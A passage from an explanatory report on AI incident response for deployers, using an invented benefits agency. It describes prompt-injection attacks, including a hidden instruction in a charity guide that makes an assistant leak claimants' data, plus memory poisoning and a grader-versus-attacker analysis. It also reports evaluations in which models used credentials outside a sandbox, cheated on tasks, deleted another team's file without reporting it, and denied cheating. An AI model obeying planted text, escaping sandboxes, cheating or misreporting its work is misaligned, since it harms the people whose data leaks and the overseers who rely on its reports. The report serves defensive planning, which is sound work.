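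The agency could use the last column as a starting point for usage limits, such as capping the number of documents one account may upload or pausing an account after a few blocked injections. Requiring a clerk's approval also lowers the risk. If the clerk catches nine out of ten harmful actions, a 1% success rate becomes 0.1%, and the yearly chance of at least one success falls from 99.3% to 39%.

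Here *n* is the number of attacks. An injection test measures how often hostile text succeeds, so applying its result to every ordinary request would greatly exaggerate the risk. The agency doesn't know how many hostile documents it will receive, so it should try several values of *n*.

### When attempts are not independent

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened in the others. This can be far from true, as one of Anthropic's own tests shows. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios in which a model operated a computer through its screen. Five of the 2,800 attempts on Claude Opus 5 succeeded, all in the same scenario. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, five successes would have been spread over about four scenarios on average, and the chance of all five landing in one would have been 1 in 38,416. Opus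 5 was evidently more vulnerable in that scenario than its average failure rate of 0.18% suggests.

Clustering can make a failure less likely but much worse. If an average failure rate of 1% comes from one deployment in a hundred that always fails and 99 that never do, a given deployment has a 1% chance of any failure in 500 attempts, instead of the 99.3% it would have if failures were independent. But the deployment that does fail will fail all 500 times. A usage limit would reduce the damage in that case, but the agency would gain more by finding out whether its own deployment is the one that fails.

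Clustering also makes a test with no successful attacks less reassuring. In the browser test with auto mode, all 1,100 attacks on Fable 5.1 failed. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate would probably be below 0.27%. But if the ten attempts in a scenario tend to succeed or fail together, the test is closer to 110 independent trials, and up to about 2.7% of similar scenarios could be vulnerable.

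Attackers can also improve between attempts. To test models that write code, Anthropic uses Shade, an automated attacker made by the security startup Gray Swan. One version succeeded in 9.26% of its attempts on Fable 5.1. A newer version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in 56.87% of attempts in the same 40 scenarios. A failure rate therefore depends on the attacker as well as the model.

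A second model may not be an independent check on the first. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) reports that 15% to 50% of attacks in Gray Swan's public contests also worked on other models. Suppose an attack gets past each of two models 1% of the time. If the models failed independently, 0.01% of attacks would get past both, but with that much overlap, 0.15% to 0.5% would.

### Prompt-injection results in system cards

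The Fable 5.1 card reports attacker success rates from zero to 57%, depending on the test. The safeguards in the last column scan incoming content for planted instructions. In the browser test, they also include auto mode's check on actions.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Successful attempts without these safeguards | Successful attempts with them |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's benchmark of known attacks | 0.1% (1.0% within 15 attempts) | Not given |
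| Coding, older attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Operating a computer | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Browsing | 2.64% | 0% |

A deployer can infer from these results that scanning is worth having for coding agents but is not enough on its own. It cut both attackers' success rates by a factor of about four and a half, but the stronger attacker still got through in 36 of 40 scenarios. An organisation whose coding agent reads files from strangers should therefore keep passwords where the agent cannot access them.

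A deployer can't take its own failure rate directly from these results. Gray Swan trained the coding attackers on the same scenarios used in the test and gave them 200 attempts at each. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually know less about their target and risk detection with each attempt, so the 57% figure is better treated as a stress-test result than as a forecast. The benefits assistant, which looks up files and doesn't write code, is more like the benchmark's tool-use scenarios, where no attack succeeded within 15 attempts. But that benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks, and a determined intruder could write new ones.

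Test results reported for one model can include answers from another. When a safety filter blocks a request to Fable 5.1, an older model answers instead. In the test with the older coding attacker, Claude Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that received a valid response, and all the successful attacks were on requests it answered. None succeeded among the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly. The 9.26% figure therefore fairly reflects what a customer of the whole service would have experienced in that test, but it is little guide to Fable 5.1 itself. The 369 results without a successful attack don't prove much either, since the true success rate could still be about 0.8%.

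The browser test "without safeguards" describes a configuration that Cowork's users never get, because Cowork always scans for injected instructions. But a supplier that builds its own browsing tool on the model may have no equivalent of auto mode. Until the supplier shows that its own safeguards work, its customers should plan around the 2.64% measured without safeguards, not the zero measured with them.

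### Sandbox escapes and cheating

Besides injection tests, which measure how a system copes with an attacker, some tests measure what an agent does by itself when a shortcut is available. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, covers Anthropic's tests of whether a model would leave its sandbox, an environment meant to limit what an agent can reach. Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox, and Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5.

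These results give an organisation still running Mythos 5 a good reason to upgrade, but not one running Opus 5.5, because a gap of 0.2 percentage points is too small to matter. Deployers should not put 3.1% into the formula above and conclude that an escape is certain within 500 tasks, because each scenario offered a way out that a well-built sandbox would not. The result is still useful for planning because it shows that a recent model will sometimes use credentials left where it can find them. Deployers should therefore remove stray credentials from the agent's machine and set an alert for any attempt to read files outside its workspace.

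In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* published cheating rates for 20 models on ordinary tasks. Each rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

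InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 were both at 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon was at 8.0%. The highest rates were 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The large gaps between models are worth acting on. A deployer that wants an unsupervised agent should be reluctant to choose a model that cheated in half its runs. The gap between 0.8% and 4.1% is harder to interpret, because a single scenario can move a model's score by up to four points. A model that scored 4.1% might cheat occasionally in every scenario, or almost always in one and rarely in the others. In the second case, a deployer could keep the agent away from that kind of task if Gray Swan disclosed the scenario.

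*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) makes a bolder claim in its headline, that such cheating is a warning about higher-stakes settings. Some evidence supports this. InternetUA notes that the OpenAI agents behind the Hugging Face breach were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, and that Anthropic research from August found that models which learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour. But neither example shows that a model's rank in Gray Swan's 25 scenarios predicts how often it will cause serious harm at a benefits agency. It is safer to tighten a model's permissions because of a high score than to loosen them because of a low one.

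*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated. This doesn't contradict Gray Swan's low rates, because a model that cheats in only one of a hundred runs has still cheated. Most of the models would not admit to cheating when asked, so incident investigators should work from logs and not from the agent's own account.

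### Why results may not carry over

A deployed system rarely has the same configuration as the one tested, so test results can overstate or understate its danger. When AISI tested OpenAI's models on a simulated company network, it switched off their cybersecurity safeguards. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect public deployment. The benefits agency's assistant, by contrast, might have permission to open files that the model could not open in testing, which could make it more dangerous than the results suggest.

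The stated configuration can also be wrong. Gray Swan found that runs labelled "without thinking" in earlier Anthropic system cards had let the models reason before answering. A more serious error affected cybersecurity tests that an outside partner had built for Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models were supposed to be in a simulation with no internet access, but they were online, and in four incidents they got into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's first search, through about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four. A wider search of about 481 million found no further cases as serious.

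Test results also go out of date quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 ten weeks after it published the Fable 5.1 card. Pogorelec reports that in early testing the new version blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests. Because most of the 5.1 coding test was blocked in this way and passed to an older model, the 5.1 results are a poor guide to 5.2.

A result can become outdated even if the model stays the same, because attacks improve. The Decoder reported that attackers succeeded against Opus 5 within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time on Gray Swan's benchmark. The September card, which used newly collected attacks, reported 4.8% for the same model. Some of the increase may come from other changes to the test, such as using older models for blocked requests.

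Selective reporting is harder to detect from outside. The September card dropped the benchmark results of some older models because recent contests had targeted them, which would have made comparisons unfair. The explanation is reasonable, but deployers still running those models got no updated results. The same rule produces flattering results for new models, because contestants tailor attacks to the models they are given, and a model that nobody has targeted yet should do well. Gray Swan's *Latest News* describes a contest in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and every model failed at least once.

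Finally, a model may behave differently because it suspects it is being tested. Anthropic looked for this in Mythos 5.2 by examining the model's internal activity during behavioural tests. It found signs that awareness of being tested had influenced a choice in 43% of the transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic's card gives almost no idea of how behaviour changed, or in which direction. A planner would naturally fear that the model behaves better when it thinks someone is watching, so that tests understate the danger. It could also go the other way. In Anthropic's four incidents, the models had been told that they were in a simulation, which may have made them bolder with systems that turned out to be real. Until a developer measures the effect, a deployer cannot correct for it by adding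 a fixed margin to the published rate. It should avoid relying on a model's good behaviour for anything that permissions could prevent.

### Independent tests, retests and the deployer's own tests

Independent testing is the best safeguard against selective reporting. Anthropic acknowledges that outside evaluators, not its own tests, caught several recent incidents. One testing partner saw Fable 5.1 read files outside its sandbox, then found that the previous model had used the same flaw.

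Some external evaluators are more independent than others. METR (2026) evaluated Mythos 5.2's ability to do AI research under an unpaid agreement. METR wrote the summary, but Anthropic could review and edit it before METR approved the final text. The findings date from 23 September and concern an early version of the model, which was released on 9 November. Gray Swan publicly ranks Anthropic's models and also provides the attack tool used in Anthropic's system cards. Readers can allow for such ties if the report discloses them, as METR's does.

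Retesting can replace outdated results, but only if someone knows that the system has changed. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a change log where deployers can look for revisions. A deployer should also retest when it changes its own instructions, tools or document store, because the developer will never see those changes.

A deployer can find out whether a published result applies to its own system only by testing that system. The agency could put hidden instructions in 300 realistic letters, give them to a copy of the assistant with invented claimant files, and count how often the assistant follows the instructions. It would need the supplier's permission, which is easiest to obtain in the contract. The software need not be expensive, since AISI has begun to release parts of its evaluation tools, building on Inspect, a free toolkit.

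Someone should also read the transcripts. NIST (2025) urges evaluators to look for cheating, because an agent can pass a test by finding an answer it would not have in real use. A letter can also fail to trigger a leak because the assistant never opened it, which should not count as a successful defence.

If none of the 300 letters worked, the agency could be fairly confident that the success rate for attacks of that kind was below 1%. To be as confident that the rate was below 0.01%, it would need about 30,000 trials without a successful attack, which is one reason to rely on permissions to prevent the worst outcomes. The agency's staff may also be less inventive than a real attacker, and the model may detect that the claimants are invented.

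A small test is more useful for detecting change. Suppose three of the 300 letters succeed before an update and 12 succeed afterwards. If the letters are independent, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in 30. The agency would have grounds to restrict the assistant's access to files immediately and ask the supplier to restore the old version.

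## The incident-response protocol, step by step

An agency can reasonably respond to a bad test result by restricting the assistant's access to files and asking the supplier for the old version. These steps will work only if the agency has already decided who may restrict access and the supplier still has the old version. An organisation writes a protocol to settle such questions before an incident starts.

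Two recent documents adapt incident response to AI. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an open project of AI and security specialists from industry, published its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* in 2025. The framework lists actions for each phase, assigns them to roles and provides six sample playbooks in a format that security software can partly run automatically. The Japanese AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) is a conceptual framework, and the institute expects to publish detailed procedures later.

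The Japanese AI Safety Institute assesses AI systems on observability, which is how well responders can see what a system did and why, and controllability, which is how precisely they can stop the part at fault. Responders who can control a system but not observe it tend to overreact because they don't know which part to stop. If they can't control the system, they can't stop the damage even when they can see what is causing it.

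Both documents extend NIST's general guide by Nelson and colleagues. The table applies their advice to the benefits agency.

| Phase | Main action | Who does it | Fact needed from the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Agree who may switch off what, and arrange a substitute | Assistant's owner, with security and legal staff | Which functions the agency can switch off separately |
| Detection | Notice and report odd answers or alerts | Any member of staff; the supplier | Known ways the system fails |
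| Triage | Decide whether it is an incident, and how serious | Incident commander | Which files and accounts the system can reach |
| Evidence preservation | Copy logs and documents before anyone changes them | Security staff and supplier | Where the logs are, and when the supplier deletes them |
| Containment | Stop the faulty part | Engineers, on the commander's order | How to disable one tool or document source |
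| Repair | Remove the cause | Engineers; supplier for the model | What changed and when; where copies of bad data may remain |
| Recovery | Test the system and reopen it in stages | Assistant's owner, with management's approval | The approved configuration; which versions are still available |
| Notification | Tell affected people, the authorities and the supplier | Legal and communications staff | What data leaked, and to whom |
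| Review | Correct the protocol and the records | Everyone involved | The supplier's own account of the cause |

### Preparation

CoSAI makes an incident commander accountable for declaring an incident and for taking a model offline. The commander consults lawyers about the shutdown, and an AI engineer does the technical work. If an agency rents its assistant and has no such engineer, the supplier has to fill the role, and the agency needs the name and phone number of someone there who can act at night. The GovAI Coalition's *AI Incident Response Plan*, a template for public agencies, advises keeping contact details on paper in case the incident affects the computers.

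CoSAI also makes providers responsible for the model, the servers and the standard safeguards. Their customers look after their own prompts and data, add filters for their particular use, and detect incidents.

Switching off an AI system also requires a working substitute. Brennen warns that finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks, so before any system goes live it needs a short-term containment plan that sets out what to do with it during that time. The benefits agency could fall back on its phone lines, but if the assistant handles 600 questions a day and a clerk can handle 40, the agency would need 15 extra clerks. Using a second AI product as the fallback might require fewer, as long as it doesn't depend on the same model. The agency can check this in both products' component inventories.

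Responders also need practice. CoSAI recommends holding a tabletop exercise, in which staff talk through an invented incident, every three months, while the GovAI Coalition asks for at least one a year. A quicker check is to have staff try filling in the *AI Incident Response Plan Form* from Virginia's Office of Data Governance and Analytics (ODGA). The form asks for the AI system's name, vendor and version, and the data sources involved, so the attempt shows which of these details staff would probably struggle to find during an incident.

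### What to log

An AI system can give different answers to the same question, so investigators can't count on reproducing a failure by asking again. CoSAI therefore advises keeping the raw outputs as well as the inputs, the settings and the system prompt, which is the standing instruction that a supplier or deployer gives the model. Its list of log fields is long. These would help most with a leak:

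| Field | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|
| Time and session number | In what order did things happen? |
| Identity | Whose question was it? |
| Prompt | Did the user type the malicious instructions? |
| Output | What did the user see? |
| Model name and version | Had the model changed? |
| Retrieved documents | Which document do all the bad answers have in common? |
| Tool calls | Which files did the assistant open? |

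The last two fields matter when the attack text is in a document, because a log of the conversation alone would show an innocent question and a terrible answer, but not the text that caused it.

Full logs at the benefits agency, however, would contain claimants' names, addresses and troubles, which would make the logs another target for thieves. CoSAI recommends privacy controls on stored prompts and, because storage is limited, advises organisations to decide during system design how long to keep data. A supplier that wants to keep its system prompt secret could log a hash of it instead, which would show whether the prompt had changed but not how.

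### Detection and triage

Logs are of little use if nobody looks at them. CoSAI cites an ordinary cloud breach at Capital One, where an intruder stole personal data on more than 106 million people in 2019. The bank's logs recorded the activity, but the bank learned of the theft only when an outsider reported it.

CoSAI recommends combining automatic checks with reports from staff, users and suppliers. A supplier's test results can help a deployer choose the checks. For example, if tests show that the assistant sometimes follows instructions in documents, the agency can set an alert for any answer that contains another claimant's case number.

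During triage, the agency decides how serious the incident is. Virginia ODGA's *AI Incident Response Playbook Template* gives the system's owner one hour to do this. An incident is critical if an unauthorised AI system has received personal information about 100 or more people, high if it is 10 to 99 people, and medium if it is fewer. Other criteria cover inaccurate decisions and breaches at vendors.

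Some of these criteria are hard to apply. In one of the template's own examples, a fraud-detection tool wrongly flags 50 legitimate benefit applications and delays them. Virginia ODGA rates this incident as high, although its critical level includes significantly inaccurate automated decisions that affect benefits. A claimant whose rent money is late might well consider the delay such a decision. An agency that adopts the template should decide how to rate such cases before an incident occurs.

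The number of people affected is also rarely known within an hour. The agency can start with the worst case that the assistant's permissions allow and lower the rating as evidence arrives. This works only if the agency knows which files the assistant can open. If one key opens all the files, the worst case is that every claimant is affected.

### Evidence and containment

CoSAI advises making forensic copies before containing an incident, because containment can destroy evidence. Virginia ODGA instead has the owner stop a system that is causing material harm before preserving the evidence.

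With a hosted assistant, the agency can usually stop the leak and still preserve the evidence. Revoking the assistant's key to the claimant files stops the leak and normally leaves the logs untouched, but deleting a document, clearing the assistant's memory or rebuilding its search index destroys evidence. The agency should therefore revoke the key, copy everything it can, and only then delete. The GovAI Coalition adds a rule from ordinary investigations that both people sign whenever one hands evidence to the other.

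CoSAI's sample playbook for poisoned document stores calls for removing the suspicious item from the search index, having staff clean it, and rebuilding the index. Contrary to CoSAI's own advice, it has no step for saving the original, so an agency that copies the playbook should add one. The agency also can't follow the advice to copy the model's weights, since it never has them. The nearest equivalent is to ask the supplier to record the exact version and settings in use before changing anything.

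The two frameworks differ most over how much to switch off. CoSAI's standard measures include taking a model offline, as well as narrower steps suited to each design, such as quarantining a document source, resetting the memory or disabling an agent's tools. The Japanese AI Safety Institute regards a full shutdown as a sign that the organisation could not see or control its system well enough. It wants designers to build in ways to stop the smallest possible part, such as one document source or one outside connection.

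The institute illustrates this with an invented case. An attacker hides an instruction in a retailer's list of frequently asked questions, and the retailer's call-centre assistant starts telling everyone that returns are free. The model's developer insists the model is normal, and the company that adapted the model finds nothing wrong in its training logs. The retailer can't establish who is at fault, so it suspends the assistant. In a version with a better outcome, monitoring software detects the edit and switches to a backup list without interrupting service.

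To contain only the faulty part, responders have to identify it correctly, and in the first hour they often don't. When claimants' files are leaking, it makes sense to stop a lot at first and restore functions as the facts come in, because stopping too little lets the leak continue, while stopping too much leads to some phone calls. When an assistant gives the wrong office hours, the agency can correct one page and leave everything else running.

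The AI Safety Institute also envisions handing this decision to software. "AI as an Incident Judge" would work out the likely cause from the system's records, choose the smallest sufficient measure from a prepared list and carry it out. It would act faster than night staff, but it would have to read the malicious text and might follow instructions in it. CoSAI suggests using AI to summarise evidence but warns that attackers can target such tools, so investigators should consider running them in an isolated environment. A cautious agency could let the software pause functions by itself but require a person to make every decision to restore them.

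### Repair and recovery

Removing a malicious document may not remove its effects. CoSAI describes a research attack called MINJA, in which a user with no special access gets an AI agent to save false reasoning in its memory. The agent later retrieves that reasoning when it answers other people. A responder who doesn't know that a system has a memory won't know to clean it, so the supplier needs to disclose where the system keeps text between conversations.

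Random variation also makes it harder to confirm a repair. Suppose a malicious document causes a leak in 30% of the answers that draw on it. If a repair did nothing, a single test question would still have a 70% chance of getting a clean answer. Nine clean answers in a row would be fairly convincing, since an ineffective repair would produce them only about 4% of the time (0.7^9). This calculation assumes that the answers are independent. The attacker may also have prepared for a question the testers didn't ask.

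Both CoSAI and Virginia ODGA list returning to an earlier model version as a remedy. An organisation that downloaded its model can keep the old file, but one that uses a hosted model can go back only if the developer still offers the old version, and developers withdraw old models. Even if the old version is available, the supplier may have rewritten the instructions and filters for the new one. A deployer should know when its current version will be withdrawn and should test a fallback, either another model or a reduced service.

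The GovAI Coalition's incident-response plan has agencies recover a system by restoring the configuration in its AI FactSheet, a standard disclosure form that describes the system. The coalition's *Annual Report for 2025* presents the plan and a registry of vendors' FactSheets as parts of the same package. The FactSheet gives responders a definite target, but an outdated one could do harm, because restoring a configuration from the day of purchase could undo a year of security fixes.

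Before reopening the system, the agency should check that the fault is gone and that the system still does its original job. CoSAI recommends restoring functions in stages, with closer monitoring and leadership approval at key points.

### Notification, sharing and review

Virginia ODGA gives agencies 24 hours to report security problems to the state's IT security centre, and 48 hours to tell people whose information has reached an unauthorised AI system. The letter to those people should explain in plain language what happened, what information was involved and what they can do. When the breach is at a vendor, the timing depends partly on the contract, so an agency can be late because its vendor was slow. These duties are separate from any report the law requires from the vendor.

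The agency can also warn organisations that are not yet affected. CISA's AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, published in January 2025, explains how AI developers, suppliers and users can voluntarily share information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities with the US government and one another. CISA developed the playbook through two exercises, the second of which tested a draft with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators that were adopting AI, according to its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*.

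For a malicious document, useful details to share would include the file's hash, its hidden text and the version of the model that acted on that text. CoSAI notes that the sender must often remove personal data first, and that this work discourages organisations from sharing.

Legal risk also discourages companies from sharing information about cyber threats. The playbook relies on a 2015 law that protects them from liability when they do. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a stopgap measure keeps these protections in place only until 11 December 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend them through 2035. If the protections lapse, a supplier's lawyers may advise it to share less. A deployer that needs prompt warnings from its supplier should require them in the contract.

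The last phase is the review, which CoSAI recommends holding within one or two weeks of resolving the incident. Virginia ODGA allows 20 business days. Reviewers usually ask whether people followed the plan. They should also compare the supplier's disclosures with the investigation's findings and correct any incorrect entries, because the next responder will rely on them.

### A poisoned document at the benefits agency

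The following incident is invented. The agency's assistant runs on a hosted model and draws on a store of documents that includes a charity's guide to housing benefits. The store imports a fresh copy of the guide every Monday at 18:00. One week, an attacker breaks into the charity's website and adds an instruction to the guide, in white text on a white background, for any AI system to look up three other claimants and include their details as examples. The assistant has a single key that opens every claimant's file.

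By Tuesday morning the assistant has used the guide in 40 answers. It obeyed the hidden text in 12 of them and revealed the details of 36 people. It also saved a summary of each conversation for the claimant's next visit.

The assistant, the supplier and the staff are the same in both versions of the story. In the first version, the supplier had told the agency these facts in advance:

- Its logs include prompts, outputs, retrieved documents and tool calls. It deletes them after 24 hours, but customers can export them.
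- The assistant saves summaries of conversations.
- The supplier last changed the model three weeks ago, and the developer has since withdrawn the old version.
- Its security staff answer a particular number at any hour.

In the second version, the agency knew none of this.

| Time | With the disclosures | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 09:10 | A claimant phones to report a stranger's details in an answer; the clerk saves a copy | The same |
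| 09:25 | The assistant's owner pauses it, revokes its key to the files and sends claimants to the phone lines | The same |
| 09:40 | She exports the last 24 hours of logs and calls the supplier's security staff | She sends a request to the supplier's ordinary support desk |
| 10:15 | The logs show the housing guide behind all 12 leaks | She suspects a model update and asks for the old version |
| 10:45 | She saves a copy of the guide and removes it; the supplier copies the 40 saved summaries, then clears them | She is waiting for a reply |
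| 12:00 | After tests, the assistant reopens for general questions, without access to files | The assistant is still off |
| 14:00 | Her team has a list of the 36 people | The supplier replies that the old version no longer exists |
| 20:00 | The limited service is running | The logs arrive, without the first two hours of the incident |
| 21:00 | The limited service is running | She finds the guide, saves a copy and removes it |
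| Wednesday 09:00 | The agency writes to 36 people | After tests, the assistant reopens for general questions, without access to files |
| 11:30 | The limited service is running | A claimant returns, and the assistant repeats a stranger's details from a saved summary; she switches it off again |
| Thursday 09:00 | The limited service is running | The agency writes to 177 people |

The most urgent decision is the same in both versions. At 09:25 the owner needed the authority to stop the assistant and a key she could revoke, and the agency could arrange both without its supplier. The disclosures didn't help her notice the leak either, since she learned of it from a claimant.

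They changed what she did next. In the first version, she exported the logs straight away because she knew they would soon be deleted. In the second, the supplier exported them at 20:00 on Tuesday, by which time all entries from before 20:00 on Monday had been deleted. Three of the 12 leaks happened in the two hours missing from the logs.

The agency's own records limited the damage by showing that the assistant had opened 150 files during the missing hours. Most were ordinary lookups for the right person, but all used the same key, so nobody could tell which nine files had reached a stranger. The agency wrote to all 150 people, plus the 27 it had identified from the surviving logs. On a scale like Virginia's, the incident's severity also rose from high to critical, since it might now have affected more than 100 people.

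The request for an old version wasted time because the version no longer existed and the model wasn't the cause. A dated list of changes would have made the owner doubt her theory at once, since an update three weeks earlier is a poor explanation for a leak that began on Monday night.

Reopening on Wednesday was reasonable given what the agency knew. It had removed the guide and cut off access to the files, and the tests were clean because the testers started new conversations. The second leak probably did little extra harm, since the claimant had already seen the same details on Monday. But the owner couldn't know that at 11:30, so she had to switch the assistant off again.

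The useful facts for these decisions were routine ones, such as how long the supplier kept its logs. An exact list of software libraries or the model's hash would not have changed any of the decisions.

The story also favours disclosure because the supplier's statements were true and the owner had read them. If they had been left unread in a procurement folder, the first agency's week would have gone like the second's. A helpful support engineer could have supplied most of the same facts by phone on Tuesday morning. The agency could have avoided the missing logs problem by keeping its own copy of every answer. A key limited to the current claimant's file would have been the best protection.

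### Evidence on preparedness

Polling suggests that many organisations would struggle with the step at 09:25. ISACA (2026), an association for people who work in IT audit, security and privacy, asked more than 3,400 of them around the world how quickly they could halt an AI system because of a security incident, and 56% didn't know. Another 32% believed they could do it within 60 minutes, while 7% thought it would take longer (ISACA, *AI Pulse Poll reveals rampant uncertainty on enterprise landscape*, 2026). Among the European respondents, 59% didn't know and 21% thought they could do it within half an hour (ISACA, 2026).

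Only 12% of respondents told ISACA that their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly. Even if all of them expected to halt a system within an hour, another 20% of respondents expected the same without such a process.

These figures measure what respondents believe, since nobody timed an actual shutdown. An auditor who answered "don't know" may have an engineer colleague who could do it in five minutes, and a confident respondent may never have tried. The poll also doesn't compare organisations by how much their suppliers disclose.

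Exercises could provide better evidence, but the organisers have published little of it. One aim of CISA's two exercises was to examine how companies respond to a multi-stage AI incident, but CISA reports no response times. In-Q-Tel runs 60-minute role-playing sessions. In one, a data scientist discovers bias in a tool for detecting faked videos while a government is relying on it to judge whether a video with grave consequences is real. Brennen presents the sessions as a way to show people why they should prepare, but also gives no measurements.

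None of this evidence isolates the effect of disclosure on incident response. The review of the Log4j flaw came closest, but the organisations that knew where they used Log4j also had better staff and more practice.

A fairly cheap experiment could separate these factors. Researchers could give the same simulated incident to 40 response teams and randomly choose 20 to receive the supplier's documents a week beforehand. Every team could phone an actor playing the supplier, who would answer truthfully but after a realistic delay. The researchers would record how long each team took to contain the leak, how many affected people it missed, and whether it reopened the system too soon. They should also record which documents each team opened, because a team that never opened them can't show whether reading them helps.

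## What United States federal buyers require of AI vendors

In the invented leak, the benefits agency recovered quickly because its supplier had told it how long the logs lasted, where the assistant saved text and whom to call at night. A buyer can use the contract to require a supplier to disclose such facts, and few buyers have more bargaining power than the US federal government. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies buy from, wrote the government's main AI clause, GSAR 552.239-7001. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026.

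### How policy becomes a contract duty

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) can instruct federal agencies but not their vendors. A vendor owes the government only what a law or its contract requires, so OMB tells agencies which terms to put in their contracts.

OMB's memorandum M-25-22, from April 2025, covers AI purchases in general. It directs agencies to secure the right to monitor a system's performance and risks, avoid dependence on a single vendor, and stop vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. Memorandum M-26-04, from December 2025, covers only large language models. It implements an executive order that limits agencies to buying models that follow "unbiased AI principles" of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Agencies must obtain at least the vendor's acceptable-use policy, a model, system or data card, guidance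 for users, and a way for users to give feedback. OMB requires these to control bias. A system card may also contain the prompt-injection results that a security team needs, but the memorandum does not require vendors to provide those results.

GSA published a first draft of its clause in March 2026 and a second in June. The June notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), was open for comment until 3 August. In late September GSA issued the final text as a class deviation, which is agency policy that departs from the published regulations before formal rulemaking.

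GSA's memorandum RGO-2026-01 governs these deviations. GSA's contracting officers may use new language immediately and must use it in new solicitations from its effective date (Koses, 2026, *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*). The language stays in force until GSA rescinds it or adopts it through rulemaking. Officers may add it to an existing contract "with appropriate consideration", meaning the government gives the vendor something in return. An agency that bought its assistant in 2025 therefore does not get the clause automatically.

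Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) reports that GSA planned to add the clause on 6 November to its Multiple Award Schedule, a large set of pre-negotiated contracts. State and local governments can also buy information technology through the schedule, so the clause could matter to the benefits agency, a state body.

### Which purchases the clause covers

The clause applies when a large language model is a material feature of a product the government buys and government data goes into or comes out of the model. Wiley lists chatbots, agents and document tools among the examples. The clause would clearly cover the benefits assistant.

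The clause does not apply if the vendor uses a model only in its own internal systems. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, adds that a contracting officer can decide to apply it anyway. Officers should consider applying it when a vendor builds its product with AI coding agents, because an agent that follows a planted instruction could put malicious code into software the government later receives.

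The clause does not cover AI other than language models. The March draft covered "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" in general, but GSA narrowed the scope in the June draft. An agency using a conventional fraud-detection model would have to negotiate its own terms to cover incidents such as the model wrongly flagging 50 benefit applications.

Where the clause applies, it overrides the vendor's standard terms, including those a user accepts by clicking. If those terms prohibited customers from testing the service, the vendor could not use them to block tests that the clause allows.

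### How the clause changed

GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the March draft, was the most demanding version.

| Term | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice after an incident | Within 72 hours of discovery, then daily updates | The same, for incidents affecting government data | Within 72 hours for a material violation of the clause; unclear whether the separate incident notice remains |
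| Disclosure of models | Every AI system used, within 30 days of award | Whether a model was adapted to non-US rules, within 30 days of award | Unclear |
| Notice of planned changes | 30 days ahead, for a new AI system or provider | 30 days ahead, for changes such as replacing a model | Unclear |
| Notice of weaker safeguards or performance | 7 days after the vendor identifies the change | 7 days | 7 days after the vendor identifies the change |
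| Access to a successor model | Reasonable efforts to give 30 days, or 15 for minor versions | The same | The same |
| Flowdown | Main contractor answers for every provider | Four sets of duties, one for each role | Terms pass to subcontractors that handle government data |
| Right to suspend use | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | The same | At any time |

GSA's March draft included a term, since dropped, that could have weakened security. It gave the government a licence to use the system for "any lawful Government purpose", the kind of demand that led to the order against Anthropic's technology. It also barred the system from refusing requests because of the vendor's own policies. Vendors use such policies to block suspicious requests, so a strict reading could have forced them to switch off some safeguards. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI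 Data Safeguarding Requirements* notes that the June version limited the licence to the purposes of the contract.

The March draft also banned foreign AI systems and components. In June, GSA asked vendors only to "maximize the use of" models under US control.

### Notice of violations and incidents

The final clause gives the vendor 72 hours to tell the contracting officer about a material violation of the clause, but a security incident may not involve such a violation. In the hypothetical leak, a vendor with every required safeguard in place could argue that it had violated nothing. If the vendor had left a promised filter off, the leak would look much more like a violation, though its lawyers might still want time to decide whether it was one.

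The March draft left less room for argument. A vendor had to report any confirmed or suspected incident within 72 hours of discovering it, using the same definition of an incident as NIST. Its report had to give the following, as far as the vendor knew them:

- the nature and scope of the incident
- the data that might be affected
- the steps already taken
- the timeline for a full resolution
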